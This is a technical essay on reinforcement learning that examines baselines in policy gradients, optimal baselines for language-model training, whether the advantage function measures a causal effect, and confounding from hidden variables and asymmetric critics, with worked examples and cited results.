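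For the three-action bandit, they proved that b* can lead to the wrong action with positive probability, while a noisier baseline leads to the best one with probability 1. b* can fall below 0.7, and drawing the second-best action then reinforces that action. Any baseline between 0.7 and 1 avoids this because every draw makes the best action more likely. Such a baseline need not be the expected return of the current policy, which was only about 0.09 at the start of these runs. The result is therefore evidence against the view that baselines matter only by reducing variance, but it doesn't support the view that the baseline has to be V.

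This happens because the agent's policy determines the data it learns from. If a separate policy chooses the actions and gives each one enough probability, and the agent corrects with importance ratios, the natural gradient converges to the best action with any bounded baseline. These probabilities can shrink over time if they shrink more slowly than 1/√t. The dependence of the data on the agent's policy is also one possible explanation for the effect that *Breaking Habits* attributes to advantages.

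These theorems cover only bandits. The ordinary policy gradient is safer than the natural one. With two actions, it converges to the better action under any bounded baseline, although in simulations the policy could stay near the worse action for a long time. Chung and colleagues' results with many states are empirical and mixed. In a grid of four rooms with goals worth 1, 0.6 and 0.3, the policies of natural-gradient agents with low baselines became less varied early, and with ε = −1 the agents got stuck on a policy that reached no goal. Agents with higher baselines mostly earned more. With the ordinary gradient, the sign of ε made little difference at first. When Chung and colleagues scaled ε to the size of the action values, the higher baseline kept the policy more varied but lowered its returns.

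Keane and Gao's experiments also show that variance and learning speed can vary independently. On a bandit with the same three rewards, but with the ordinary gradient and a milder start, b* reduced the variance but did not speed up convergence. They also trained PPO agents to land a simulated spacecraft, with 50 runs per method. Three versions had almost the same gradient variance but different learning curves, and plain PPO learned slightly faster than the other two. A version with per-parameter baselines had much higher variance but learned about as fast as the rest.

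### Convergence with unbounded variance

V did well in the three-action bandit even though it didn't give the lowest variance and started no higher than 0.7. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) explains why. It proves that the natural policy gradient with V as its baseline converges to the best policy with probability 1, and that its expected shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates. Without a baseline, and with positive rewards, the same algorithm can settle on a worse action.

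Lower variance cannot be the explanation, because the variance grows without limit as the policy becomes deterministic, with or without the baseline V. Apart from bounded terms, the variance is the sum over actions of r(a)²/π(a) without a baseline, and of (r(a) − V)²/π(a) with V. In the running example, the variance of the natural gradient with V is about 28 at p = 0.9, 388 at p = 0.99 and 3,990 at p = 0.999. Nearly all of it comes from the rare episodes in which the agent goes left, and those updates push the agent hard towards going right.

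V changes how quickly the agent commits to an action. Suppose the agent keeps drawing the 0.7 action. Without a baseline, each draw raises that action's logit by at least 0.7α, so the combined probability of the other actions shrinks exponentially. The probabilities of drawing another action then have a finite sum over all future steps, which leaves a positive probability that the agent never draws one.

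With V as the baseline, the reward counts only as 0.7 − V. As the action comes to dominate the policy, V approaches 0.7 and the increments to the action's logit shrink. The logit then grows only like log t, and the probability of the other actions shrinks no faster than 1/t. The sum of 1/t over all steps is infinite, so the agent is certain to try another action eventually. Once draws of the best action have raised V above 0.7, the formerly dominant action has a negative advantage and starts to lose probability.

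Mei and colleagues show that 1/t is the exact boundary, because the agent may never sample the other actions again if their probability shrinks by a faster power of t. The benefit depends on V being the policy's own expected return, which is also what makes Q − V a comparison with what the agent would normally have got. But V helps here by slowing the agent's commitment to one action, and the agent still learns about the other actions only by trying them.

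The guarantee depends on strong conditions. The policy must have a separate logit for every action in every state, and the baseline must be the exact state value rather than an estimate. When rewards are noisy, the step size in the proof depends on the true mean reward of the sampled action, which a real agent does not know. For problems with many states, the proof assumes exact action values and a nonzero chance of starting in each state.

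Convergence can also be very slow. In a simulation with 20 actions, the best had a mean reward of about 0.97 and the second-best about 0.95. Rewards were very noisy, and the policy started with 88% of its probability on the second-best action. It stayed near that action for about 8 million updates before moving to the best one.

### Optimal baselines for language models

Recent work on language models has revisited b* because long responses make gradients noisy and a group baseline only estimates V. *DORA* (2026) writes b* as the mean reward plus a term that depends on how reward varies with gradient size. Computing that term requires the gradient norm of every sampled response, which *DORA* describes as generally impractical for text generation. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) extends the formula to off-policy data, where each response's weight also depends on its importance ratio.

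*On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) avoids computing gradient norms by assuming that tokens have nearly orthogonal gradients of similar size. The squared score of a response is then proportional to its length, and b* becomes the length-weighted mean reward. If a model gives one correct answer of 1,000 tokens and three wrong ones of 3,000 tokens each, the ordinary group mean is 0.25 and the length-weighted mean is 0.1.

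In their experiments, their method's average accuracy for a single answer was 68.5% on AIME 2024, a maths competition, against 68.0% for GRPO. On AIME 2025 it was 50.0% against 50.2%. The gap was larger in the share of problems with at least one correct answer out of 16, at 85.3% against 81.3% on AIME 2025. But GRPO also divides by the standard deviation and their method does not, so the comparison does not isolate the baseline's effect.

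*The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contradicts the length assumption with measurements showing that, among responses to the same prompt, longer ones tended to have smaller total squared scores. Li and colleagues instead estimate each token's squared score from the model's output probabilities, as 1 − 2π(y) plus the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens. For a choice between two tokens this equals 2(1 − π(y))², so a token the model was almost sure to produce gets almost no weight. At each token position, their baseline averages the later rewards of the responses in the group, weighted by the squared scores each response has accumulated so far.

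They trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open language model, on maths problems with freshly sampled responses. The table gives the peak accuracy during training, in percent.

| Baseline | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO's group mean | 25.3 | 31.4 | 80.9 | 90.5 |
| Length-weighted mean | 27.3 | 35.3 | 84.5 | 93.3 |
| Estimate of b* per response | 30.1 | 33.1 | 80.6 | 90.8 |
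| Estimate per token | 30.3 | 37.3 | 85.1 | 93.4 |

With the per-token baseline, groups of four responses did about as well as groups of 32 while using about two thirds fewer generated tokens. Training also stayed stable where other methods collapsed after a sudden rise in gradient size. Li and colleagues attribute the collapses to variance, and their results make that plausible.

The middle rows of the table fit the explanation less well. The length-weighted mean beat the per-response estimate of b* on three of the four benchmarks, even though its weights are wrong according to Li and colleagues' measurements. Peak scores also don't show whether performance later collapsed. Chung and colleagues held the variance fixed while changing the baseline. None of these comparisons does that, so they cannot separate the effect of lower variance from the effect of changing which responses training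 reinforces.

Right-or-wrong rewards probably make language models less prone to the trap in the bandit examples. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, any baseline strictly between 0 and 1 reinforces correct answers and discourages wrong ones. But commitment can still reduce variety, because a sampled correct answer becomes more likely relative to equally correct ones that the model did not sample.

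Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, use the baseline to control this variety. They replace the group mean with a quantile of the rewards, which is always 0 or 1 when answers are scored as right or wrong. The baseline is 0 on hard prompts, so only the rare correct answers produce an update, and 1 on easy prompts, so only the remaining mistakes do. About 80% of responses then have an advantage of zero. In their experiments, this kept the policy's entropy, a measure of its variety, from collapsing or exploding, and improved the accuracy of single answers.

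Their account matches Chung and colleagues' in outline: low baselines reduce entropy and high ones raise it. But in the formula behind their proof, the expected first-order change in entropy depends on the baseline, which is impossible for an exact on-policy gradient. The formula includes the baseline's effect on the logit of the sampled response but omits the matching shift in all the other logits. The effect may still be real, because their training reuses data with clipped ratios, so the expected update can depend on the baseline.

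## The advantage as an interventional contrast on the action

The evidence so far concerns how a baseline affects training. The causal reading is a claim about the difference Q(s,a) − V(s) itself, so it needs a separate argument.

### The argument

The argument has three steps:

1. Given everything the policy conditions on, the only other influence on the action is the agent's own randomness. So E[G | s, a] = E[G | s, do(a)].
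2. V(s) is the expected return if the policy makes the choice.
3. So A(s,a) = E[G | s, do(a)] − E[G | s], which contrasts forcing a with letting the policy choose.

Most of the work happens in the first step. To choose an action, the agent computes π(a|s) for each action and then draws a random number U. The return depends on the state, the action and everything else that happens afterwards, including later random draws. Call all of that W, and write the return as g(s,a,W). Given the state, U is independent of W, so the fact that U happened to select a carries no information about W:

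E[ G | s, a ] = E[ g(s,a,W) | s, U selects a ] = E[ g(s,a,W) | s ] = E[ G | s, do(a) ]

The last equality holds because do(a) replaces the random draw with a constant and changes nothing else. The second equality fails in the aspirin example because a headache influences both whether people take aspirin and how they feel later.

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, prove more generally that if we condition on all the direct causes of an action, observing the action and setting it lead to the same predictions. They argue that an agent learning from its own experience meets this condition because it has access to the causes of its actions. In their example from a sport like hockey, a player shoots exactly when healthy and close to the goal. Such a shot goes in if the goalkeeper is injured, which is true half the time. Among healthy players close to the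 goal, half of the observed shots score, and if a coach ordered such a player to shoot, the chance of scoring would also be one half. The equality can fail for an observer who doesn't know whether the player is healthy. The next section discusses this problem.

The first step also requires that the policy sometimes take the action in the given state. In the example, a healthy player close to the goal always shoots, so experience contains no passes from that state, and the conditional expectation of the return after a pass is undefined. Many policies give every action some probability, but if that probability is tiny, the agent may have to wait a long time for evidence.

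The second step is close to a definition, since leaving the agent alone has the same expected result as having an experimenter draw the action from π. But V has to be the value under π. If the data come from an older policy that went right 20% of the time, the average return in the running example is 100.4, while V for a policy with p = 0.5 is 101.

All of this concerns averages over many visits to a state. Schulte and Poupart separate two questions about an action the agent did not take. Suppose a player shot instead of passing. The first question is what would have happened if the player had passed, given only the state and the fact that the player shot. An agent learning online can answer this with conditional probabilities. The second question is the same, but also given that the shot missed. Answering it requires a causal model of the environment.

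### What would have happened normally

Pan and colleagues are the main source of the claim that the advantage is a causal effect. They start from the Neyman–Rubin framework in statistics, which defines the effect of a treatment as the difference between its outcome and the outcome under another treatment. With more than two actions, it isn't clear which other action to compare against, so they compare each action with "what would have happened normally", an idea they take from Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock's work on causation. The effect of an action on any quantity X is then E[X | s, a] − E[X | s], which is the advantage when X is the return.

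Pan and colleagues' formula contains no do-operator. They say they can leave it out because they consider only fully observed environments, which have no confounders, and they expect other environments to need more sophisticated treatment.

This restriction is stronger than necessary for an agent that learns from its own actions. Suppose an agent steers by a camera image and can't see around corners. Given the image, its random choice of action is independent of whatever is around the corner, so E[G | image, a] still equals E[G | image, do(a)]. Both expectations average over the hidden situations consistent with the image. Lal makes a similar point, that policy-gradient learning remains viable under partial observability if the agent can randomise its actions, and that problems arise when causal claims are based on other people's records.

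Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, have since extended the method to partially observed environments. They replace the state with the history h of observations, actions and rewards, so the advantage becomes Q(h,a) − V(h). On 47 Atari games, an agent that used the history reached an aggregate score of 2.79, against 2.33 for one that used only the latest few frames. This comparison measures performance and doesn't test whether the estimated advantages equal the effects of actions.

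The word "normally" is more questionable than the restriction. It can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and a policy defines only the first. If a driving agent nearly always speeds, speeding has an advantage close to zero, however dangerous it is, and keeping to the limit counts as abnormal. This is fine for training, where the aim is to find which departures from current behaviour would increase the return. But someone who asks what the speeding caused probably wants a comparison with driving at the limit.

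### Small advantages and habitual actions

The policy's average includes the action under evaluation. To separate it out, write Q(s,¬a) for the average value of the other actions, weighted by how often the policy takes them. Then

V(s) = π(a|s) Q(s,a) + (1 − π(a|s)) Q(s,¬a)

and subtracting this from Q(s,a) gives

A(s,a) = (1 − π(a|s)) (Q(s,a) − Q(s,¬a))

*Breaking Habits* derives this identity and bases its argument on it. The advantage is the difference in expected return between an action and its alternatives, reduced in proportion to the probability that the agent would have taken the action anyway.

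In the running example, where the gap is always 2, this explains the advantages at p = 0.9, which are 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for going right and 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8 for going left. The ninefold difference in size comes entirely from how often the policy already goes right. At p = 0.999 the advantage of going right is only 0.002, but going right still matters, because an agent forced to go left would still lose 2.

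With two actions, we can undo the shrinkage by dividing by 1 − π(a|s). With more than two, Q(s,¬a) also depends on how the policy divides probability among the other actions, and changing that division can even change the sign of an advantage. Suppose the agent in the running example can also stop, which is worth 80.

| | Right | Left | Stop | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 102 | 100 | 80 | |
| Early policy | 50% | 40% | 10% | 99 |
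| Advantage | 3 | 1 | −19 | |
| Later policy | 60% | 40% | 0% | 101.2 |
| Advantage | 0.8 | −1.2 | −21.2 | |

The advantage of going left is positive while the agent sometimes stops and becomes negative once it never stops, even though the environment and the value of going left are unchanged. A positive advantage means only that an action is better than the agent's current average, so it may still be worse than another action the agent already takes.

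When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, a policy usually assigns zero probability to any single action. The factor 1 − π(a|s) is then 1, but the reference is still the policy's full distribution over actions, so it changes when the policy changes.

### Effects that pass through later choices

An action can also influence the return through the agent's later decisions. The advantage is a total effect because it includes this influence along with every other causal path from the action to the return.

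We can calculate this in Schulte and Poupart's hockey example, where a shot ends the attack. After a pass, the team keeps the puck near the goal half the time, and the player faces the same choice again. Their player always shoots in this state, but suppose a healthy player shoots with probability q each time. A goal is worth 1 and there is no discounting. Then Q(shoot) = 0.5 and Q(pass) = 0.5 V, and averaging the two with weights q and 1 − q gives V = q/(1 + q).

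| Probability of shooting | Q(shoot) | Q(pass) | V | A(shoot) | A(pass) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.41 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.25 |

As the player shoots more often, passing becomes more valuable because the player will make better use of the next chance. The gap between the actions therefore falls from 0.45 to 0.25, which is a real change in the effect of passing now. The advantage of shooting falls to zero when the player always shoots, because the policy's average then equals the value of a shot.

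"The effect of passing" is therefore incomplete unless we specify how the player will behave afterwards. An agent's behaviour changes during training, so an earlier estimate of an action's advantage may no longer be right, even if the action's direct consequences haven't changed.

It may seem strange, then, that advantages computed for an old policy can guide a change to a new one. Pan and colleagues point to a result that Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002. For an old policy π and a new policy π′,

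J(π′) − J(π) = Σₛ d′(s) Σₐ π′(a|s) A(s,a)

Here A is the advantage under the old policy, and d′(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s under the new one. The formula comes from the discounted sum of r + γV(s′) − V(s) over an episode of the new policy, where s′ is the next state and V is the old policy's value function. Neighbouring values cancel, so the sum is the episode's return minus the value of its first state. The expected value of r + γV(s′) − V(s) given s and a is A(s,a), so averaging the sum over the new policy's episodes gives the formula.

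Suppose the player goes from always shooting to shooting half the time. The average old advantage of the new choices is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−0.25) = −0.125. The player now faces the choice 4/3 times per attack on average, so the formula gives a loss of 1/6. This matches the table, where V falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The old advantages give the exact change in value if we weight them by how often the new policy visits each state. In practice the agent has only the old policy's visits, which approximate the new policy's visits well when the change is small.

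### Actions with only immediate effects

Pan and colleagues illustrate the appeal of advantages with a chain of states. At each state the agent chooses up, for a reward of 1, or down, for a reward of 0. Both choices lead to the same next state, so the agent's current action cannot affect later rewards.

Take a chain of 128 states without discounting, and an agent that goes up half the time. In the first state, Q(up) is 1 + 127 × 0.5 = 64.5 and Q(down) is 63.5. If the agent later learns to go up 90% of the time, the same two values become 115.3 and 114.3. Nearly all of each number comes from choices that the first action doesn't influence. The advantages are much simpler:

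A(s,up) = 1 − π(up|s)

A(s,down) = −π(up|s)

They depend only on the policy in the present state, because the expected later rewards are the same in Q and V and cancel.

Their first proposition extends this to effects that last for a while and then fade. Suppose that from some later time t′ onwards, the present action no longer affects the expected value of the agent's state. The part of the return from t′ onwards then contributes equally to Q and V, so the advantage equals the action's effect on the rewards before t′ and does not depend on how the agent behaves after t′.

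Pan and colleagues say that this condition may be too strict to hold in most cases. It holds approximately if, for example, the agent has to pass through the same doorway whatever it does first, or if its distribution over states converges regardless of where it started. It fails in environments they call "tree-like", where each action leads to a different branch. There the advantage depends on behaviour far into the future, and they expect it to be unstable too.

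For less tidy environments, they hypothesised that advantages at least change less than Q-values during training, which would make them easier to learn. They tested this on a simplified version of the game Breakout. After training an agent for 50 rounds, they picked 1,024 of the states it had visited and ran 128 simulations for every action under each round's policy. The advantages changed less from round to round than the Q-values did.

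But they measured absolute changes, and Q-values include a large component common to all actions. As an agent improves, its expected return rises in most states, so Q(s,a) rises for every action while the advantages need not change. The experiment confirms that this shared component causes much of the drift. Comparing the changes with the typical gap between actions would have been a more demanding test, since the agent has to learn that gap.

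### Learning the advantage directly

The usual way to estimate an advantage is to learn V and compare it with observed rewards. V depends on all later behaviour, so Pan and colleagues looked for a way to learn A by itself.

Agents often learn values by bootstrapping, which means updating the value of a state using the next reward plus the learned value of the next state. Pan and colleagues show that nothing similar works for advantages. In their counterexample, the first choice leads to one of two states and gives no reward. Each of those states has only one available action, which gives a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the other. An action without alternatives has an advantage of zero, so the first reward and the next advantage are both zero on either branch and don't distinguish the better one.

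Their solution, Direct Advantage Estimation, uses the fact that advantages average to zero under the policy. Let Â be any function with this property. Subtracting Â(s,a) from the reward at each step doesn't change the expected return, but it can change how much returns vary. They prove that, for the states and actions the policy reaches, the true advantage is the function that minimises

E[ ( G − Σₜ γᵗ Â(sₜ,aₜ) )² ]

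In the running example at p = 0.9, subtracting 0.2 from the return after going right and −1.8 from the return after going left makes both 101.8, which removes all the variation. Subtracting half as much would give 101.9 and 100.9.

In practice, a neural network outputs a number for each action, and the algorithm subtracts the policy-weighted average of these numbers so that the resulting corrections average to zero. It fits the sum of these corrections along an episode to the return, which Pan and colleagues describe as learning to distribute the return rather than to predict it. To avoid waiting for episodes to end, they also fit a value function and use it in place of the rewards after a fixed number of steps. This makes the estimates depend on later behaviour again, but only slightly if the effects of the first actions have faded by then.

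They compared the method with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the standard technique, which combines observed rewards with a learned V. On the 128-state chain, where the true advantages are known, GAE produced better policies early in training. Direct estimation overtook it later and came much closer to the true advantages.

They then trained PPO agents with each method on five simplified Atari games and 49 full ones. Direct estimation performed better on all five simplified games. The table gives the results for the full games, based on the last 100 training episodes. Results on a game count as similar if the methods' one-standard-error ranges overlap.

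| Network | Direct estimation better | GAE better | Similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30 | 11 | 8 |
| Wider | 34 | 9 | 6 |
| Deeper | 32 | 8 | 9 |

The comparison was somewhat uneven. Pan and colleagues tuned two settings for their own method on the simplified games, but ran GAE with settings that others had tuned for PPO. They also raised the number of parallel copies of the game from 8 to 1,024 for both methods, and found this to be the most important change for direct estimation. GAE might have done better with settings chosen for 1,024 copies.

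Even a win in a perfectly fair comparison would be little evidence about causality, because both methods try to estimate the same A(s,a). An ablation on the simplified games illustrates this. One alternative, which learned Q and V separately and subtracted them, did worst. Another, which learned a centred advantage but fitted it one step at a time, did better, though not as well as the full method. All three aim at the same contrast, so the differences in performance must come from how well or how quickly each method estimates it.

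The method also makes it hard to set the causal reading against the statistical one, since it finds the supposed causal effect by minimising a variance. Pan and Schölkopf note that later work showed direct estimation to be equivalent to learning control variates for evaluating a policy. Here the two readings describe the same calculation. (*Skill or Luck?* (2024) repeats the causal claim and extends the method to off-policy data by splitting the return into skill and luck, which a later section covers.)

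### Other reference actions in medicine

Statisticians who study sequences of medical treatments face the same choice of reference and have made it differently. They call a set of decision rules, one for each stage of treatment, a dynamic treatment regime. *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (2025) credits the statistician S. A. Murphy (not the Murphy who wrote *Reinforcement Learning*) and James Robins with pioneering the search for the best regime.

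*Optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (S. A. Murphy, 2003) describes a programme to prevent behavioural problems in children. Every semester, a counsellor scored how well each family was functioning. A score of 8 or less meant 16 home visits in the next semester, a score from 9 to 16 meant 8 visits, and a higher score meant 4. The effect of 16 visits could be measured against no visits, 8 visits, the number staff usually arranged, or the best possible number.

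Murphy chose the best possible number. Write Q* for the expected outcome when every later decision is optimal. The regret of a treatment is then

regret(s,a) = maxₐ′ Q*(s,a′) − Q*(s,a)

It is zero for the best treatment and positive for any worse one. In reinforcement learning terms, it is the negative of the advantage under an optimal policy.

Robins (2004), in *Optimal Structural Nested Models for Optimal Sequential Decisions*, used what statisticians call blip functions. A blip compares a treatment with a fixed reference, often no treatment, and again assumes optimal decisions afterwards:

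blip(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,0)

The regret of a treatment is the largest available blip minus the treatment's own blip, so the blips determine the regrets. *Demystifying Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Moodie, Richardson and Stephens, 2007) shows that Murphy's model is a special case of Robins's.

For the hockey player, the best policy is always to shoot. If passing serves as the reference treatment, the contrasts are as follows.

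| Contrast | Compared with | Later choices | Shoot | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage, player shoots 10% of the time | The player's usual mix | As now | 0.41 | −0.05 |
| Advantage, player shoots 50% of the time | The player's usual mix | As now | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| Regret | The best action | Optimal | 0 | 0.25 |
| Blip | Passing | Optimal | 0.25 | 0 |

Regrets and blips don't change with the player's habits. That suits medicine, where researchers want a rule for future patients and don't need to preserve the habits of the doctors in the data. But both contrasts assume optimal later decisions, which the researcher is still trying to find. An agent improving its policy in small steps doesn't need to know those decisions, because it only needs to know what would be better than its present behaviour.

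All of these contrasts need the first step of the argument. In Murphy's version, each treatment decision must be independent, given the recorded past, of how the patient would respond to every possible treatment. This is true in a trial that randomises treatment at every stage and, Murphy adds, in computer experiments that draw each decision from a distribution depending only on past information. An on-policy agent in a simulator chooses its actions this way.

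Murphy's method for estimating regrets also partly resembles direct advantage estimation. It fits a sum of regrets to the outcome by least squares and, at each stage, subtracts the average regret under the treatment probabilities in the data. The estimate relies on variation in treatment that the past does not explain. Murphy notes that the method cannot estimate the decision rules if the past fully determines the treatment. The same problem arises with the player who always shoots.

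### Whether subtracting V adds anything

There is a strong objection to crediting the baseline with any of this. For two actions in the same state, V(s) cancels:

A(s,a) − A(s,a′) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)

If the first step of the argument holds, the right-hand side is already the causal effect of taking a instead of a′. That step is about how the agent draws its actions and doesn't involve V.

The differences between Q-values in the chain of 128 states support the objection, although the chain seemed to favour advantages. Q(up) − Q(down) is 1 in every state, whatever the agent does later. This gap is even more stable than the advantages, which still change with the policy in the present state. Comparing two expected returns from the same state removes the irrelevant later rewards, whether an action is compared with another action or with the policy's average.

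Kakade and Langford's formula doesn't need V either. Since V(s) is the average of Q(s,a) under the old policy,

Σₐ π′(a|s) A(s,a) = Σₐ (π′(a|s) − π(a|s)) Q(s,a)

A baseline drops out of the right-hand side for the same reason it drops out of the expected gradient. *Breaking Habits* makes the strongest case for advantages but acknowledges that its argument would not matter if agents followed the exact gradient.

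The best reply is the practical one that an agent sees the return of only one action at a time, so it can't subtract the return of an action it didn't take. It can estimate V from all its visits to similar states, whichever actions it took there, and use that as a reference. This is a good reason to use V, but it concerns estimation. The gap between two actions is the same with any baseline, and V only sets the zero point at the agent's expected return under its current policy.

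## Hidden common causes: when the advantage measures association

The definitions of Q and V don't mention how the agent draws its actions. Both are conditional expectations, so the advantage is

A(s,a) = E[ G | s, a ] − E[ G | s ]

When the advantage measures association, it is how much an observer who knows the state should change their forecast of the return after learning that the agent took action a. Philosophers call this news value. In Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, an act is as good as the news that one has performed it. This view is now called evidential decision theory.

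An action can predict a higher return without causing it. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* explains that acts can be correlated with states of the world that they don't influence. This led some philosophers to causal decision theory, which calculates expected utility from beliefs about what causes what. The advantage differs from the action's causal effect on the return when something left out of the analysis influences both the action and the return.

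### A hidden cause in logged data

Suppose we have records of another agent's decisions. They contain its actions and returns but not a hidden variable U, which was 0 or 1 with equal chance. The agent could observe U, and it took action 1 with probability 0.8 when U was 1 and 0.2 when U was 0. Otherwise it took action 0. The return was 10U − a, where a is the action, so action 1 always lowered the return by 1 compared with action 0.

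Half of the records show action 1. U was 1 in 80% of those records, so the average return for action 1 is 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. For action 0 it is 0.2 × 10 = 2. If someone set the action from outside, U would still be 1 half the time whichever action they chose.

| | Action 1 | Action 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return in the records | 7 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Conditional advantage | +2.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Return if the action is set from outside | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
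| Interventional advantage | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

The figure of +2.5 is a correct forecast. Someone who hears that the logged agent took action 1 should expect a return of 7 instead of 4.5. But the figure is a bad basis for choosing an action, because taking action 1 lowers the return.

Subtracting V doesn't fix this, because the error is in Q. The gap between the two actions stays at +5, although the true effect is −1. A logit policy with p = 0.5 trained on these records gets an expected update of 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 towards action 1, while the true gradient is −0.25. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes the same structure in general terms, where selecting the records with a given action also changes the distribution of U among them.

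More records would not help either, because a second world without U would produce exactly the same ones. In that world, action 1 returns 9 with probability 0.8 and −1 otherwise, and action 0 returns 10 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, so action 1 does raise the expected return by 5. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) lists confounding as a separate source of error, and proposes estimating its size and correcting for it.

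Methods that address other weaknesses of logged data leave the bias in place. Conservative Q-learning, a popular offline algorithm, lowers the estimated values of actions that seldom appear in the data. This doesn't remove the bias here because both actions in the example are equally common. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) makes the general point that poor coverage of actions and hidden confounding are separate problems.

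Measuring something related to U can help. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey that includes some experiments, simulates one-step decisions such as setting a price. The logged agent acts on a biased estimate of a hidden U, and the learner has a noisy but unbiased estimate. Policies that used the noisy estimate kept earning a high reward as the logged agent's bias grew, while standard policies got worse.

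How much such a proxy helps depends on its accuracy. If the records in our example include a reading that matches U 90% of the time, action 1 still looks better by 1.8 among records with the same reading. With a reading that matches U 99% of the time, the estimate is −0.6, which at least has the right sign.

A better remedy is available if the logged agent recorded the probability with which it drew each action. We can then divide each return by that probability before averaging. For action 1 this gives

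0.4 × 9/0.8 + 0.1 × (−1)/0.2 = 4

where 0.4 and 0.1 are the shares of records that combine action 1 with U = 1 and with U = 0. The same calculation for action 0 gives 5. These are the interventional values, although U itself is still missing from the records. Importance ratios can therefore correct for a hidden cause, provided that their denominator is the probability the logged agent actually used. The overall frequency of the action, 0.5 here, doesn't work.

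Subtracting a baseline can remove the confounding only if the baseline depends on U. Subtracting 10U leaves −1 after action 1 and 0 after action 0, which is the right contrast. But this requires a record of U, and with that record Q could condition on U directly.

### Data from the agent's own choices

An agent that can't observe U but samples its own actions avoids this problem, as does the agent that steers by camera. If it takes each action half the time, its average returns approach 4 and 5, and its estimated advantages approach −0.5 and +0.5. Variation in U slows learning but doesn't bias the estimated difference between the actions.

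The agent can lose this protection when it reuses old data. Suppose an early version of its policy goes right 20% of the time and earns 50 from its later choices, while a newer version goes right 80% of the time and earns 100 from them. Going right itself has no effect. If the agent pools equal numbers of episodes from the two versions, 80% of those that go right come from the better version, so going right appears to be worth 90 and going left 60. The version of the policy is a common cause of the present action and the later ones, so the agent has to compare returns within a version or weight them by the recorded probabilities.

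A related mistake affects models that learn from an expert's records and then act for themselves. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize worth +1 and the other a frog worth −1. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it, so in the records the expected reward is 1 after either choice. A model that imitates the expert without knowing where the prize is will average 0.

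In this game Q and V are both too high by 1, so the advantage of each box is zero, which happens to be correct. The advantages become wrong if we add a safe option worth 0.5 that the expert occasionally takes. We would then estimate from the records that opening a box is worth 1, more than the safe option, when it is worth 0 for the copying model.

Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a self-delusion. After opening box 1, the model infers that the prize must be there, because the opened box always held the prize in its training data. They also give a version with five slot machines, where the expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Suppose the model picks machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice as evidence, its probability that machine 3 is the best rises from 20% to 33%, when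 it should fall to 8%. In two of three sample runs of 20 rounds each, a model that made this mistake settled on a wrong machine. A model that treated its choices as interventions ended up mostly on the best machine in all three.

Reinforcement learning notation usually prevents confusion between association and causal effect. Ortega and colleagues point out that the notation treats an action as an index that selects a distribution over outcomes, which gives the interventional effect. But the distributions must still be correct, and an agent that estimates them from an expert's records reintroduces the confounding.

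### Critics with less information than the policy

Bias can also arise inside the training algorithm. Engineers who train an agent in a simulator often give the policy its history of observations and the critic the simulator's exact state. The state includes much that the policy can't observe, but it may leave out information from that history.

Such a critic does not bias the policy gradient when used as a baseline on full returns, because the state carries no information about which action the agent drew once the history is given. Bootstrapping from the critic, however, can introduce bias.

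Suppose an agent can ask a guide which of two doors hides a prize, at a reward of −1, or go straight to the doors. The right door gives a reward of 10 and the wrong one −10. After asking, the agent picks the right door; otherwise it guesses. Asking is therefore worth 9 and not asking is worth 0. The state at the doors consists of the agent's position and the prize's location, so it doesn't show whether the agent asked. If the agent asks half the time, a critic that receives only the state learns to predict 5 at the doors.

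| Estimate | Ask | Don't ask | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full return | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Full return minus a baseline of 4.5 | 4.5 | −4.5 | 9 |
| First reward plus the state critic's prediction | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| First reward plus the prediction of a critic with state and history | 9 | 0 | 9 |

When the state critic's prediction replaces later rewards, the agent learns to stop asking. This is because asking affects the return only through what the agent remembers, and the prediction omits that causal path.

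Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, prove that state critics are biased in general. Two histories may imply the same beliefs about the state and still lead the policy to act differently. The histories then usually have different values, but a state critic makes the same average prediction after both. If the critic doesn't receive the time step, the value of a state is often not well defined, because the same state can follow histories of any length. The critic's target then keeps shifting with the latest data. Baisero and Amato instead give the critic both the history and the state, and they prove that its exact values leave the policy gradient unbiased.

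The comparison of the critics used eight navigation tasks that require an agent to gather and remember information. In two of them, the agent has to visit a priest to learn which exit leads to heaven and which to hell. The state critic was competitive on only one task and failed completely on four. The critic with both inputs matched or beat the alternatives on all eight and was the only one to solve the two heaven-and-hell tasks.

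A critic given only the history also failed on those two, even though it lacks this bias. Baisero and Amato attribute the failure to the difficulty of learning a useful summary of the history. Their critic outperformed the state critic, which fits the theory, but something other than this bias must explain why it also outperformed the history critic.

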